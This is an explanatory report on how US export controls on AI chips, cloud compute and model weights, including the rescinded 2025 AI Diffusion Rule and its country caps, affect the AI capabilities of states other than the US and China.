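# How restrictions on AI chips and AI models affect the capabilities of smaller states

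## What is restricted, and what counts as a capability gap

Restrictions on AI chips and AI models are government limits on who may buy, rent, copy or use them. The United States and China host nearly all leading AI developers, so every other country is treated here as a smaller state, including both Germany and Malawi. The United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since extended licensing to many other countries and, in 2026, to some models. The question is whether these restrictions make smaller states weaker relative to others, and by how much. Building and running AI also takes money, electricity and skilled people, and a state short of those would trail the leaders even without restrictions.

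### Compute and models

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. In training, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the model can do. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, requires an enormous number of chips at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on AI export controls, gives a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Inference, or running a finished model, uses the weights to compute answers without changing them. One copy of a model needs far fewer chips than its training did, although a service with many users needs many copies. A state may therefore have enough compute to run a good model but far too little to train one.

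Users send requests to a hosted model over the internet, while the developer keeps the weights and can cut off access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies, but users have to supply the chips to run them.

### Where a government can cut access

A government can restrict the sale of chips, the rental of computing power, the transfer of model weights or access to hosted models, and some of these restrictions have an effect sooner than others.

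Blocking chip sales works slowly, because chips already in a foreign data centre keep running and only later purchases are affected. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes software from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, that can report which country some of the company's chips are operating in. Nvidia says the software cannot disable the chips.

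Renting chips avoids the need to import them. A firm in Nairobi, for example, can lease time on chips in Virginia. The cloud company that owns the chips meters their use for billing and can withdraw access at once. US regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. By February 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend those rules to cloud computing.

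A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the whole model. A control on weights only works before the file is transferred. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list for the first time. It rescinded the rule that May.

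A hosted service can become unavailable within hours. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented.

Restricting one way of getting compute shifts demand to the others. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on rented computing would lead some firms to buy or smuggle chips instead, while making chips easier to buy would reduce demand for renting. A ban on one form of access may therefore reduce a state's compute by much less than the amount the ban covers.

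### How a US export licence works

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled good, software or technology to a foreign place or person. The exporter first checks whether the item is on the control list, then whether it needs a licence for that destination, and finally whether the buyer or intended use adds a further requirement. If a licence is needed, officials decide the application under a policy set in advance, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review.

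US controls on advanced chips vary by destination and by who owns the buyer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporters need a licence to send these chips to countries on several US lists, including the list of states under a US arms embargo, unless the country also belongs to certain favoured groups. Officials presume denial for Macau and the embargoed states, including China, and approval for the rest. They also presume denial for a buyer in one of the remaining countries if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in an embargoed state.

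Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and US law applies to them there through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under US rules if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Shipping a chip designed with American software from Taiwan to a third country can therefore require US permission, depending on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

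Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Whether this rule covers someone who only sends questions to a hosted model is unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

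The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by sending a private letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for a given transaction. According to the legal journal Just Security, the department has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

### Measuring a chip

The rules need a number that says how powerful a chip is, and that number is total processing performance, or TPP:

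TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, summed over all its processing units. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts that as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so without this factor a chip would look twice as powerful if its maker quoted the speed for a shorter format.

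The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989.4 trillion operations. Multiplying the operations by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at 1,978.9 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives the same result. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations at 16 bits, double the figure used here, because it assumes that the chip can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern, which the legal measure does not count.

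The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips below 21,000 to case-by-case review for China and Macau, provided that their memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory, is also under a limit. The bandwidth limit covers memory performance, which TPP doesn't measure. Nvidia's H200 has the same processors and TPP as the H100, but its larger and faster memory helps it run big models. For whole shipments, the application rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require exporters to add up the TPP of every chip. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million. Researchers often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing its total TPP by roughly 16,000.

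### Three capability gaps

A capability gap is how far a state's AI capabilities fall short of the frontier, of a regional rival's capabilities, or of what a particular task requires. These gaps can widen or narrow independently.

Suppose neighbouring states A and B each own 20,000 H100-equivalents and have each ordered 30,000 more from American suppliers. The leading country has 2 million. A's health service needs 5,000 to run a model that reads medical scans.

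| State A's position | Both get licences | Neither does | Only B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute as a multiple of A's | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| B's compute as a multiple of A's | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shortfall for the medical task | None | None | None |

If Washington refuses both states, A falls much further behind the frontier, stays level with its neighbour and can still read its scans as before. If Washington refuses only A, A is just as far behind the frontier, but its neighbour and rival now has two and a half times its compute. The rival's advantage would matter a good deal to A's defence ministry but would not affect its hospitals.

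For some tasks, the capability a state needs depends on its opponent. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that much of cyber defence, such as sorting through system logs or deciding which software flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model. But attackers improve too, and they can get tools through stolen access or open weights regardless of what the defender's government has lost. Woodward and Rogoyski call a capability that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity". In this kind of work, a state can fall below the required level even if it keeps all its chips.

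### The added gap

Only part of any gap is the work of a restriction. That part is the added gap:

added gap = observed gap − gap expected without the restriction

In the example, a refusal leaves A 100 times behind the leader instead of 40, an added gap of 60. That assumes A could have used all 30,000 chips. If its electricity grid could power only 10,000 more chips, a licence would have brought A's total to 30,000 and left it about 67 times behind, so the added gap would be about 33. If the grid could power no more chips, the added gap would be zero, although the observed gap would still be 100.

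Nobody observes the second term, so an analyst has to estimate what the state would have bought, powered and put to use, and also what it obtained by other routes after the refusal. The choice of unit alone can affect the result more than any of these estimates. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank IFP, forecast the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 if there were no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling. Its estimates ranged from 21 to 49 times, depending on which number format was used to rate Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The uncertainty is likely to be worse for a smaller state with few published figures, since China is one of the most closely studied cases.

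Licensing records would help, but most are secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2023 rule that the law requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless release serves the national interest, with limited exceptions for Congress. Even complete records would miss sales that never reached the application stage, such as when a supplier quietly stops quoting prices to a small market. One commenter on the chip controls warned that firms unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and drop legitimate exports. The Bureau disputed that the rules were so hard to understand, but simplified them.

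### Weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised Interdependence* that the shape of economic networks gives one government this kind of power over many others. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. Many services also become more useful as more people join, and firms at the centre learn more than firms at the edge. Over time, a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic, and they are mainly in rich countries, above all the United States. Companies built these hubs for efficiency and market share, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

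A state needs institutions to exploit its position in a network. Through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, the United States and its allies could both gather intelligence and cut countries off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States gathered intelligence on a vast scale but had no domestic institutions for making its companies cut other countries off. For AI, export licensing gives it a way to do so. Licensing also provides some intelligence. Tang and Tran describe how licences for selling H200 chips to China require exporters to disclose who will use the chips remotely.

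The theory fits AI imperfectly. Farrell and Newman exclude markets such as oil, which have many interchangeable suppliers and no single point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI but concede that the hub is "a handful of products" and the cloud systems behind them rather than a network. The chokepoint lasts only while those products have no close substitute.

Farrell and Newman also predict that using a hub for coercion drives other states away from it. States stay while the benefits of belonging outweigh the drawbacks, and each act of coercion adds to the drawbacks. They cite China, which reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers. They think American power would be in greater danger if allies in western Europe left, because those states control important hubs or could credibly build their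 own.

Woodward and Rogoyski think the rush to find alternative suppliers after the June 2026 order confirms the prediction. But a few months of searching is weak evidence of leaving, and Farrell and Newman's reasoning about Europe depends on its ability to build a replacement. A poorer state may have just as much reason to leave but no means of building one. It could turn to Chinese models, but China can restrict those too.

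## How far behind smaller states would be without restrictions

Most smaller states would trail the United States by a wide margin even if it let them buy every chip they wanted. Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in AI computing in May 2025, according to Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. Yet the 2023 chip rule does not require a licence for ordinary buyers in these countries, and all three have long records in supercomputing. The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, which left about 10% for everyone else.

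### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer estimates, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. This leaves about 18% for all smaller states together. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, breaks Epoch AI's estimates down by year. The American share was between 60% and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

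The 18% probably overstates what smaller states have for their own use. Customs records show where chips arrived, but some are then shipped elsewhere. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Other chips stay in the country, but foreign customers use them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting it remotely, much of it in Southeast Asia.

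Ownership of AI compute is also more concentrated than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone has roughly a quarter. That is more than all smaller states combined have received, though the two figures overlap because some of Google's chips are in those states.

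The older cluster figures require more caution. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the database behind them covered only 10 to 20% of world cluster performance, and Epoch AI has since retired the database. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. The common statement that the United States and China have 90% of frontier compute is based on this database. Data centre counts are an even poorer guide, because a small office server hall and a site with 100,000 AI chips can each count as one. The United Nations University reports more than 5,400 data centres in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country.

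### Leading models and national programmes

Model development is even more concentrated. *Research and Development*, part of the 2026 AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. Other summaries of the index give about 50 and 30, perhaps because the underlying list changed. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* lists five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. These counts give a small research model the same weight as a huge commercial one. Poleg instead added up estimated training compute, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

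Governments elsewhere have responded with their own programmes, most of them small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched its Sovereign AI Index in April 2026 to track them. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, and 40% of those countries had only one. Investment is far more concentrated than the projects. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, ten countries account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

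CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) measures government effort rather than national capability. An infrastructure project with a published budget qualifies if public bodies contribute at least $2 million, and a model or data project qualifies if they contribute at least $250,000. The index excludes the United States, China, and private projects without government backing. It includes projects that governments have only announced, so a country's total can include money that may never be spent.

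### What the frontier costs

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the price of a single chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, the chips for a frontier cluster of 100,000 would cost $3 billion, not counting buildings, networking and salaries.

Electricity costs far less than the chips but can be harder to get. The world's AI chips amounted to 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents need at least 67 megawatts. A year's supply would cost about $47 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 2% of the price of the chips. But the cluster would use more than an eighth of the electricity in a country whose grid supplies 500 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 of the newest chips would need more, since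 each draws more power than an H100.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) projects that the cost of training a single frontier model will rise from $50 million to $50 billion, on a chart running from 2022 to 2032. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown at a similar pace, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a state that matched the largest site in the world and then stopped building would have less than a third of the largest site's capacity a year later.

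Reaching the frontier once is therefore much easier than staying there. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American companies would spend about $764 billion on capital investments in 2026. Few governments could spend even a small fraction of that every year. A state with enough money might still not get the chips, because chip production also became a limit in 2026. CNAS reports that even American AI companies cannot get enough chips.

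### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

While the frontier becomes more expensive, the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equivalent model about every eight months:

compute needed after *t* months = original compute × 2^(−*t*/8)

A training run that cost $300 million would cost $37.5 million two years later and about $4.7 million after four years, even if chips got no cheaper.

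These two trends give a rough estimate of how many years behind the frontier a state's budget would leave it. Let *F* be the cost of a frontier training run today and *B* the state's budget. Let *g* be the factor by which the frontier cost grows each year, and *h* the factor by which a fixed capability gets cheaper each year. A model that was at the frontier *L* years ago cost *F*/*g*^*L* at the time and would cost *F*/(*g*^*L* × *h*^*L*) today. Setting that equal to *B* and solving for *L* gives:

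*L* = ln(*F*/*B*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*)

Halving every eight months makes *h* about 2.8, and Woodward and Rogoyski's range for *g* is 2 to 3.5. A state that can afford a tenth of the frontier cost would then be 1 to 1.3 years behind. A state that can afford a hundredth would be 2 to 2.7 years behind, and one that can afford a thousandth would be 3 to 4 years behind. If a state's budget stays the same while the frontier cost grows, its lag grows by five to six and a half months every year.

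This calculation assumes that the state's engineers can use every improvement the leaders have made, which is optimistic where skilled people are scarce or the leaders keep their methods secret. It also leaves out falling chip prices, which would shorten the lag. It covers only models trained from scratch, and adapting an open-weight model costs far less.

Some newer evidence also points to falling costs, though more for running models than for training them. HumanXAI (2026), summarising the Stanford index, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. A model with fewer parameters generally needs fewer chips to run, but similar scores on several benchmarks don't establish that the two models are equally capable in general. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks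 over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

### Which limit binds first

The first constraint on the United Arab Emirates, a rich small state, is permission to import advanced chips. Its May 2025 agreement with Washington, which Egan describes, would let it import 500,000 of them a year and includes a planned five-gigawatt campus. Five gigawatts is about half the power that all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. The country has the money and electricity to plan on that scale, and it can hire foreign engineers.

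Singapore is also rich, but it faces different limits. It and Switzerland have the most AI researchers per head in the world, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Demand is high too. The Next Web (2026) reports that 61% of people in Singapore use generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States. But the island has little land and imports almost all of its fuel, so a lack of electricity would probably rule out a very large training cluster before a lack of money did. Access to chips is now limited as well, because in November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. ChinaTalk notes that buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips in Singapore without a licence, while a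 Singaporean competitor has to apply for one.

South Korea, a middle-sized economy, has the skills to train large models and does not face that requirement. A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1, from scratch with government support. According to CNAS, the consortium started with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, expanded to 1,536, and trained for about 73 days. That is at most 112,000 chip-days, or little more than a day's work for a cluster of 100,000 H200s. The run would have cost about $8 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. The formula above gives a lag of about 2.3 to 3 years when this is compared with a frontier run costing $1.5 billion.

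Lack of money keeps South Korea from the frontier. The country could afford one cluster of 100,000 chips, but the $764 billion that the five American companies are projected to spend in 2026 is more than a third of its annual economic output. Its government would need several billion dollars for a first cluster and much more each year to keep its position.

A state can also have more compute than it is ready to use, as India does. It has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, and has attracted data centres with generous tax concessions. But Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that Indian users leave much of the domestic capacity idle, even at subsidised rates. More chips would add little to India's capabilities until more of its companies and researchers can use the ones it already has.

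Low-income countries can afford far fewer chips than the number at which American officials worry about exports. Even South Africa, which is much richer, is starting small. A project at the University of Cape Town and one in Ghana were the first two compute projects that CNAS tracked in sub-Saharan Africa. The Cape Town project's infrastructure grant is about $4.2 million, enough for 140 chips at $30,000 each if the university bought nothing else. The university plans to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third. A low-income country would usually have less to spend, a weaker grid and fewer trained engineers, although figures on skills in such countries are scarce. The need for export permission can still matter to these countries if cautious suppliers avoid small markets.

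### How much difference restrictions could make

This evidence may mean that restrictions matter little because other limits hold states back first. The strongest support is that Germany and France could buy chips freely and still had only marginal shares. India's idle capacity and the small budgets in most of the CNAS index also support this reading. For most states, restrictions probably add almost nothing to the gap with the frontier, because these states would not have bought enough chips to come near it.

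Restrictions may matter most for the few states able to pay for compute. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed public investment, so refusing chips to two or three of them could remove much of the compute that governments outside the United States and China plan to build. These states also have few other suppliers. Nvidia provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and more than 60% of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one.

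Both readings can be right because they describe different states. The evidence that restrictions have little effect is strong for distance from the frontier but much weaker for the other two capability gaps. Refusing South Korea 1,500 chips would hardly have changed its position relative to the United States, but it would have prevented the training of A.X K1. The same number of chips could determine which of two poorer neighbours has the stronger AI programme.

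The limit that a state meets first can also change. As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, many more states may be able to afford a training run in 2028 that only the richest could afford in 2026, and some of them may then find that their first obstacle is getting a licence rather than finding the money. But they will also need fewer chips to reach that capability, and a small order is easier to get approved or to fill by other routes.

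Restrictions can also affect more than chip purchases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. A country with no plans to buy thousands of chips would lose little from a chip ban, but its companies, hospitals and ministries may already depend on hosted models that a foreign government can cut off.

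## The 2025 plan to cap chip exports country by country

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation of January 2025 that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in the last week of the Biden administration, gave companies until 15 May to comply, and abandoned it days before that deadline. The rule extended chip controls from China and a few dozen other countries to the whole world, and set a numerical cap on how much compute a smaller state could buy.

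### Allied, middle and embargoed countries

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, then relaxed that requirement for some countries. Eighteen allies, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were almost exempt. Companies headquartered in those countries could buy chips for use there without a licence once they had certified that they would follow the rules. Officials would by default deny licences for China, Russia, Iran and other states under a US arms embargo. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, formed a middle group.

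The allied list did not match America's alliances. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states belong to NATO but were in the middle group, as were Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and Yemen. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the grouping to Washington's belief that these governments had not yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like its own. The location of a company's headquarters also mattered, so a Polish firm building a data centre in Germany would still have needed a licence.

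### The cap and its exceptions

Each middle-group country could receive chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta. Officials would presume approval up to the cap and refuse applications beyond it. The cap was cumulative, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more chips. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count.

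Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer each year, needed no licence and did not count towards the country's cap. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell into this category, especially those from universities and hospitals. But the exemption did not cover sales through distributors, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters. That could have excluded some buyers in small markets, where manufacturers may not sell directly.

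A government could double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving Washington assurances on export controls and technology security.

Companies could also apply for approval as trusted buyers, whose chips did not count towards the country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A company from a middle-group country could apply for a national approval, with a limit in each country that would have risen from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Two approved companies in the same country would each have had their own limit.

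To be approved, an applicant had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from its supply chain, report its chips twice a year and meet security standards designed for sensitive US government data. The rule also prohibited windows in the core server areas. A large cloud company could have afforded to meet these requirements more easily than a new national champion in a poorer state.

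Companies from the allied group could apply for a broader approval covering data centres almost anywhere. Approved companies could place up to 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-group country and up to 25% across all of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 140,000 in Malaysia, nearly three times what all unapproved buyers there could have imported under the cap.

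### Model weights and frontier training

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would have refused licences by default for recipients headquartered outside the allied group. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, so it would have covered fewer of the older closed models as open models improved. It did not restrict the use of hosted models, so people in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur could still have used an American model over the internet.

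The chip cap alone would not have kept a middle-group country below the 10^26 threshold. A large training run might achieve 40% of an H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The time needed on 50,000 of them is:

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 58 days

A country would have had to put nearly its whole allocation into one cluster to do this. For larger clusters, the rule relied on a separate restriction that barred approved companies from training such a model outside the allied countries without permission. They could only fine-tune one, using at most a quarter of the operations used in the original training run.

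Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips covered by US law. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this claim, since foreign developers might not know of it or might not accept it.

### The case for the rule

American officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Gibson Dunn quotes BIS's finding that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. They had also rented computing power abroad. Controls aimed only at China could not stop either practice, whereas a cap would leave fewer spare chips in third countries. The small-order exemption weakened this argument, because a hundred front companies could in principle have together bought 170,000 H100s a year without a licence. However, exporters had to collect a signed statement from each buyer and notify BIS before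 larger shipments.

The second aim was to keep the most advanced training in the United States and allied countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could support powerful cyberattacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The White House also had a commercial motive, which was to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

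According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the limits for approved companies in middle-group countries so that their clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. Few states could have come that close anyway. By the estimate in the previous section, a state able to spend a tenth of the cost of a frontier training run would already be 1 to 1.3 years behind, so the limit would mainly have held back states able to spend more.

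For some countries, the rule was looser than what it replaced. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any purchase of these chips. The small-order exemption would have spared many of them from needing one. Poland and Malaysia had faced no such requirement, so the rule only added restrictions for them.

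### When a cap binds

A cap adds to a capability gap only if the state would otherwise have bought more chips than the cap allows:

chips lost to the cap = planned chips − permitted chips, or zero if the plan is within the limit

The table applies this to three plans for 2025 to 2027, in H100-equivalents. It assumes the state could pay for and power every chip, and ignores small orders.

| Chips planned | Lost under the basic cap | Lost if government assurances double the cap | Lost with a doubled cap and one approved company |
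|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 600,000 | 550,000 | 500,000 | 180,000 |

The cap would not have affected a state planning to import 5,000 chips. Even a single buyer could have imported that many over three years under the small-order exemption, without using any of the country's cap. A state planning to import 100,000 could have bought only half of them under the basic cap. If the leading country had 2 million, it would have had 40 times as many chips as that state instead of 20 times as many. The state could have avoided the whole loss by giving the US government the assurances it wanted, so it would have had to give up either compute or some freedom in its policy towards China.

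The allocation was first come, first served, so a private data centre could have used it up before the government placed its own order. CSIS expected governments to respond by deciding which national projects got the chips.

The plan could have widened the gap between a country and its neighbour even where it barely changed the country's gap with the frontier. It capped chip exports to Portugal and Poland but not to neighbouring Spain and Germany. Poland would have had to negotiate to buy more than 50,000 chips.

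### Which countries would have reached the cap

Several European and Middle Eastern members of the middle group had far fewer chips than the cap allowed. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which opened in 2024, has 10,752 Nvidia processors roughly equivalent to H100s. That is about a fifth of the cap, and none would have counted because they arrived before 2025. Poland's Helios has 440 processors of the same type, and Nvidia's own Israel-1 system in Israel has 2,048 H100s. These figures are for individual machines, not whole countries, but they suggest that public research computing in these countries could have grown several times over before reaching the cap.

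Commercial data centres could have reached the cap much sooner. In October 2025, after BIS had dropped the rule, the British company Nscale announced plans to install about 12,600 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal. CSIS calculates that the cap amounted to about 13,200 GB300s, so the project would have used nearly all of Portugal's allocation. But as a British company, Nscale could have applied for the broader approval, which would have exempted its chips from the cap.

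CSIS gives data centre capacity in megawatts for the countries with the largest plans, mostly using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment, 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts.

| Country | Planned capacity that CSIS reports | Multiple of the 70 megawatts needed for a full cap |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 3,500 MW by 2027 | 50 |
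| India | About 3,000 MW | 43 |
| Indonesia | Up to 500 MW at one campus | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 406 MW from one company group | 6 |
| Singapore | 300 MW pledged in 2024 | 4 |

These multiples are upper limits, because data centres also do ordinary computing and companies do not finish every project they plan. In Malaysia, nearly half of the capacity was designed for advanced Nvidia chips, which is still enough for about 25 times the cap. Singapore would have been close to its cap if it had used even a quarter of its new capacity for AI, but its electricity shortage would have limited it anyway.

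The cap would have reduced Malaysia's AI capabilities less than its supply of chips. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, more than a sixth of the total. Blocking that capacity would have deprived Malaysia of investment, tax revenue and jobs, but the compute was not going to serve Malaysian users. India's plans depended more on American cloud companies, and CSIS thought this would partly protect those plans.

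The cap fixed the total computing power a country was permitted, so it would have shrunk only relative to the frontier. If the largest AI site keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years, and a fixed allowance will fall behind at the same rate. CSIS also argues that the cap would have shrunk over time, because 50,000 H100s equal only 13,200 GB300s and perhaps 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. This is misleading if it suggests that the country would have had less computing power, since each newer chip does more.

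### Objections and reactions

On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission objected that it divided EU members, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule misguided and predicted that it would damage American competitiveness without improving security. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, also campaigned against it. CSIS expected that investment to take Oracle over the 7% limit for a single country. Both companies stood to lose sales or investments.

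Defenders of the plan could argue that the caps would have constrained few countries, since SemiAnalysis found that more than 75% of AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and the allied countries. Harithas accepts that few middle-group states were serious contenders at the frontier, but he thinks telling them they may not try is quite different. He expected even states with no immediate use for 50,000 chips to resent the cap.

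He also expected the rule to make the middle group more dependent on American cloud companies at first. A Malaysian data centre operator with loans to repay could not have waited long for its own approval, and would probably have leased its space to an American company that already had approval. Moving to another supplier later would have meant transferring data, retraining staff and rewriting software.

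Harithas predicted that middle-group states would look for alternatives in the longer term. They would first try to join the allied group. Some might then turn to China, while others might pool their resources in a "Third Way" and develop their own simpler chips, good enough for most applications but not for frontier AI. The exemption for open weights gave them another reason to build on open models, many of which are Chinese.

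The paper's figures suggest that a quick switch to Chinese chips was unlikely. Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's, and SemiAnalysis projected that China would make only 1.8 million of them by the end of 2025, when American companies would have 14.3 million chips that were more powerful. China would have needed most of its output at home. A joint chip programme among middle-group states would have taken years and a lot of money, which most of them lacked. Open-weight models were the easiest alternative because they required no new factories.

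### Withdrawal

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, citing damage to relations with dozens of "second-tier" countries among its reasons. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. In June 2026 the cap was still in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Regional stability*).

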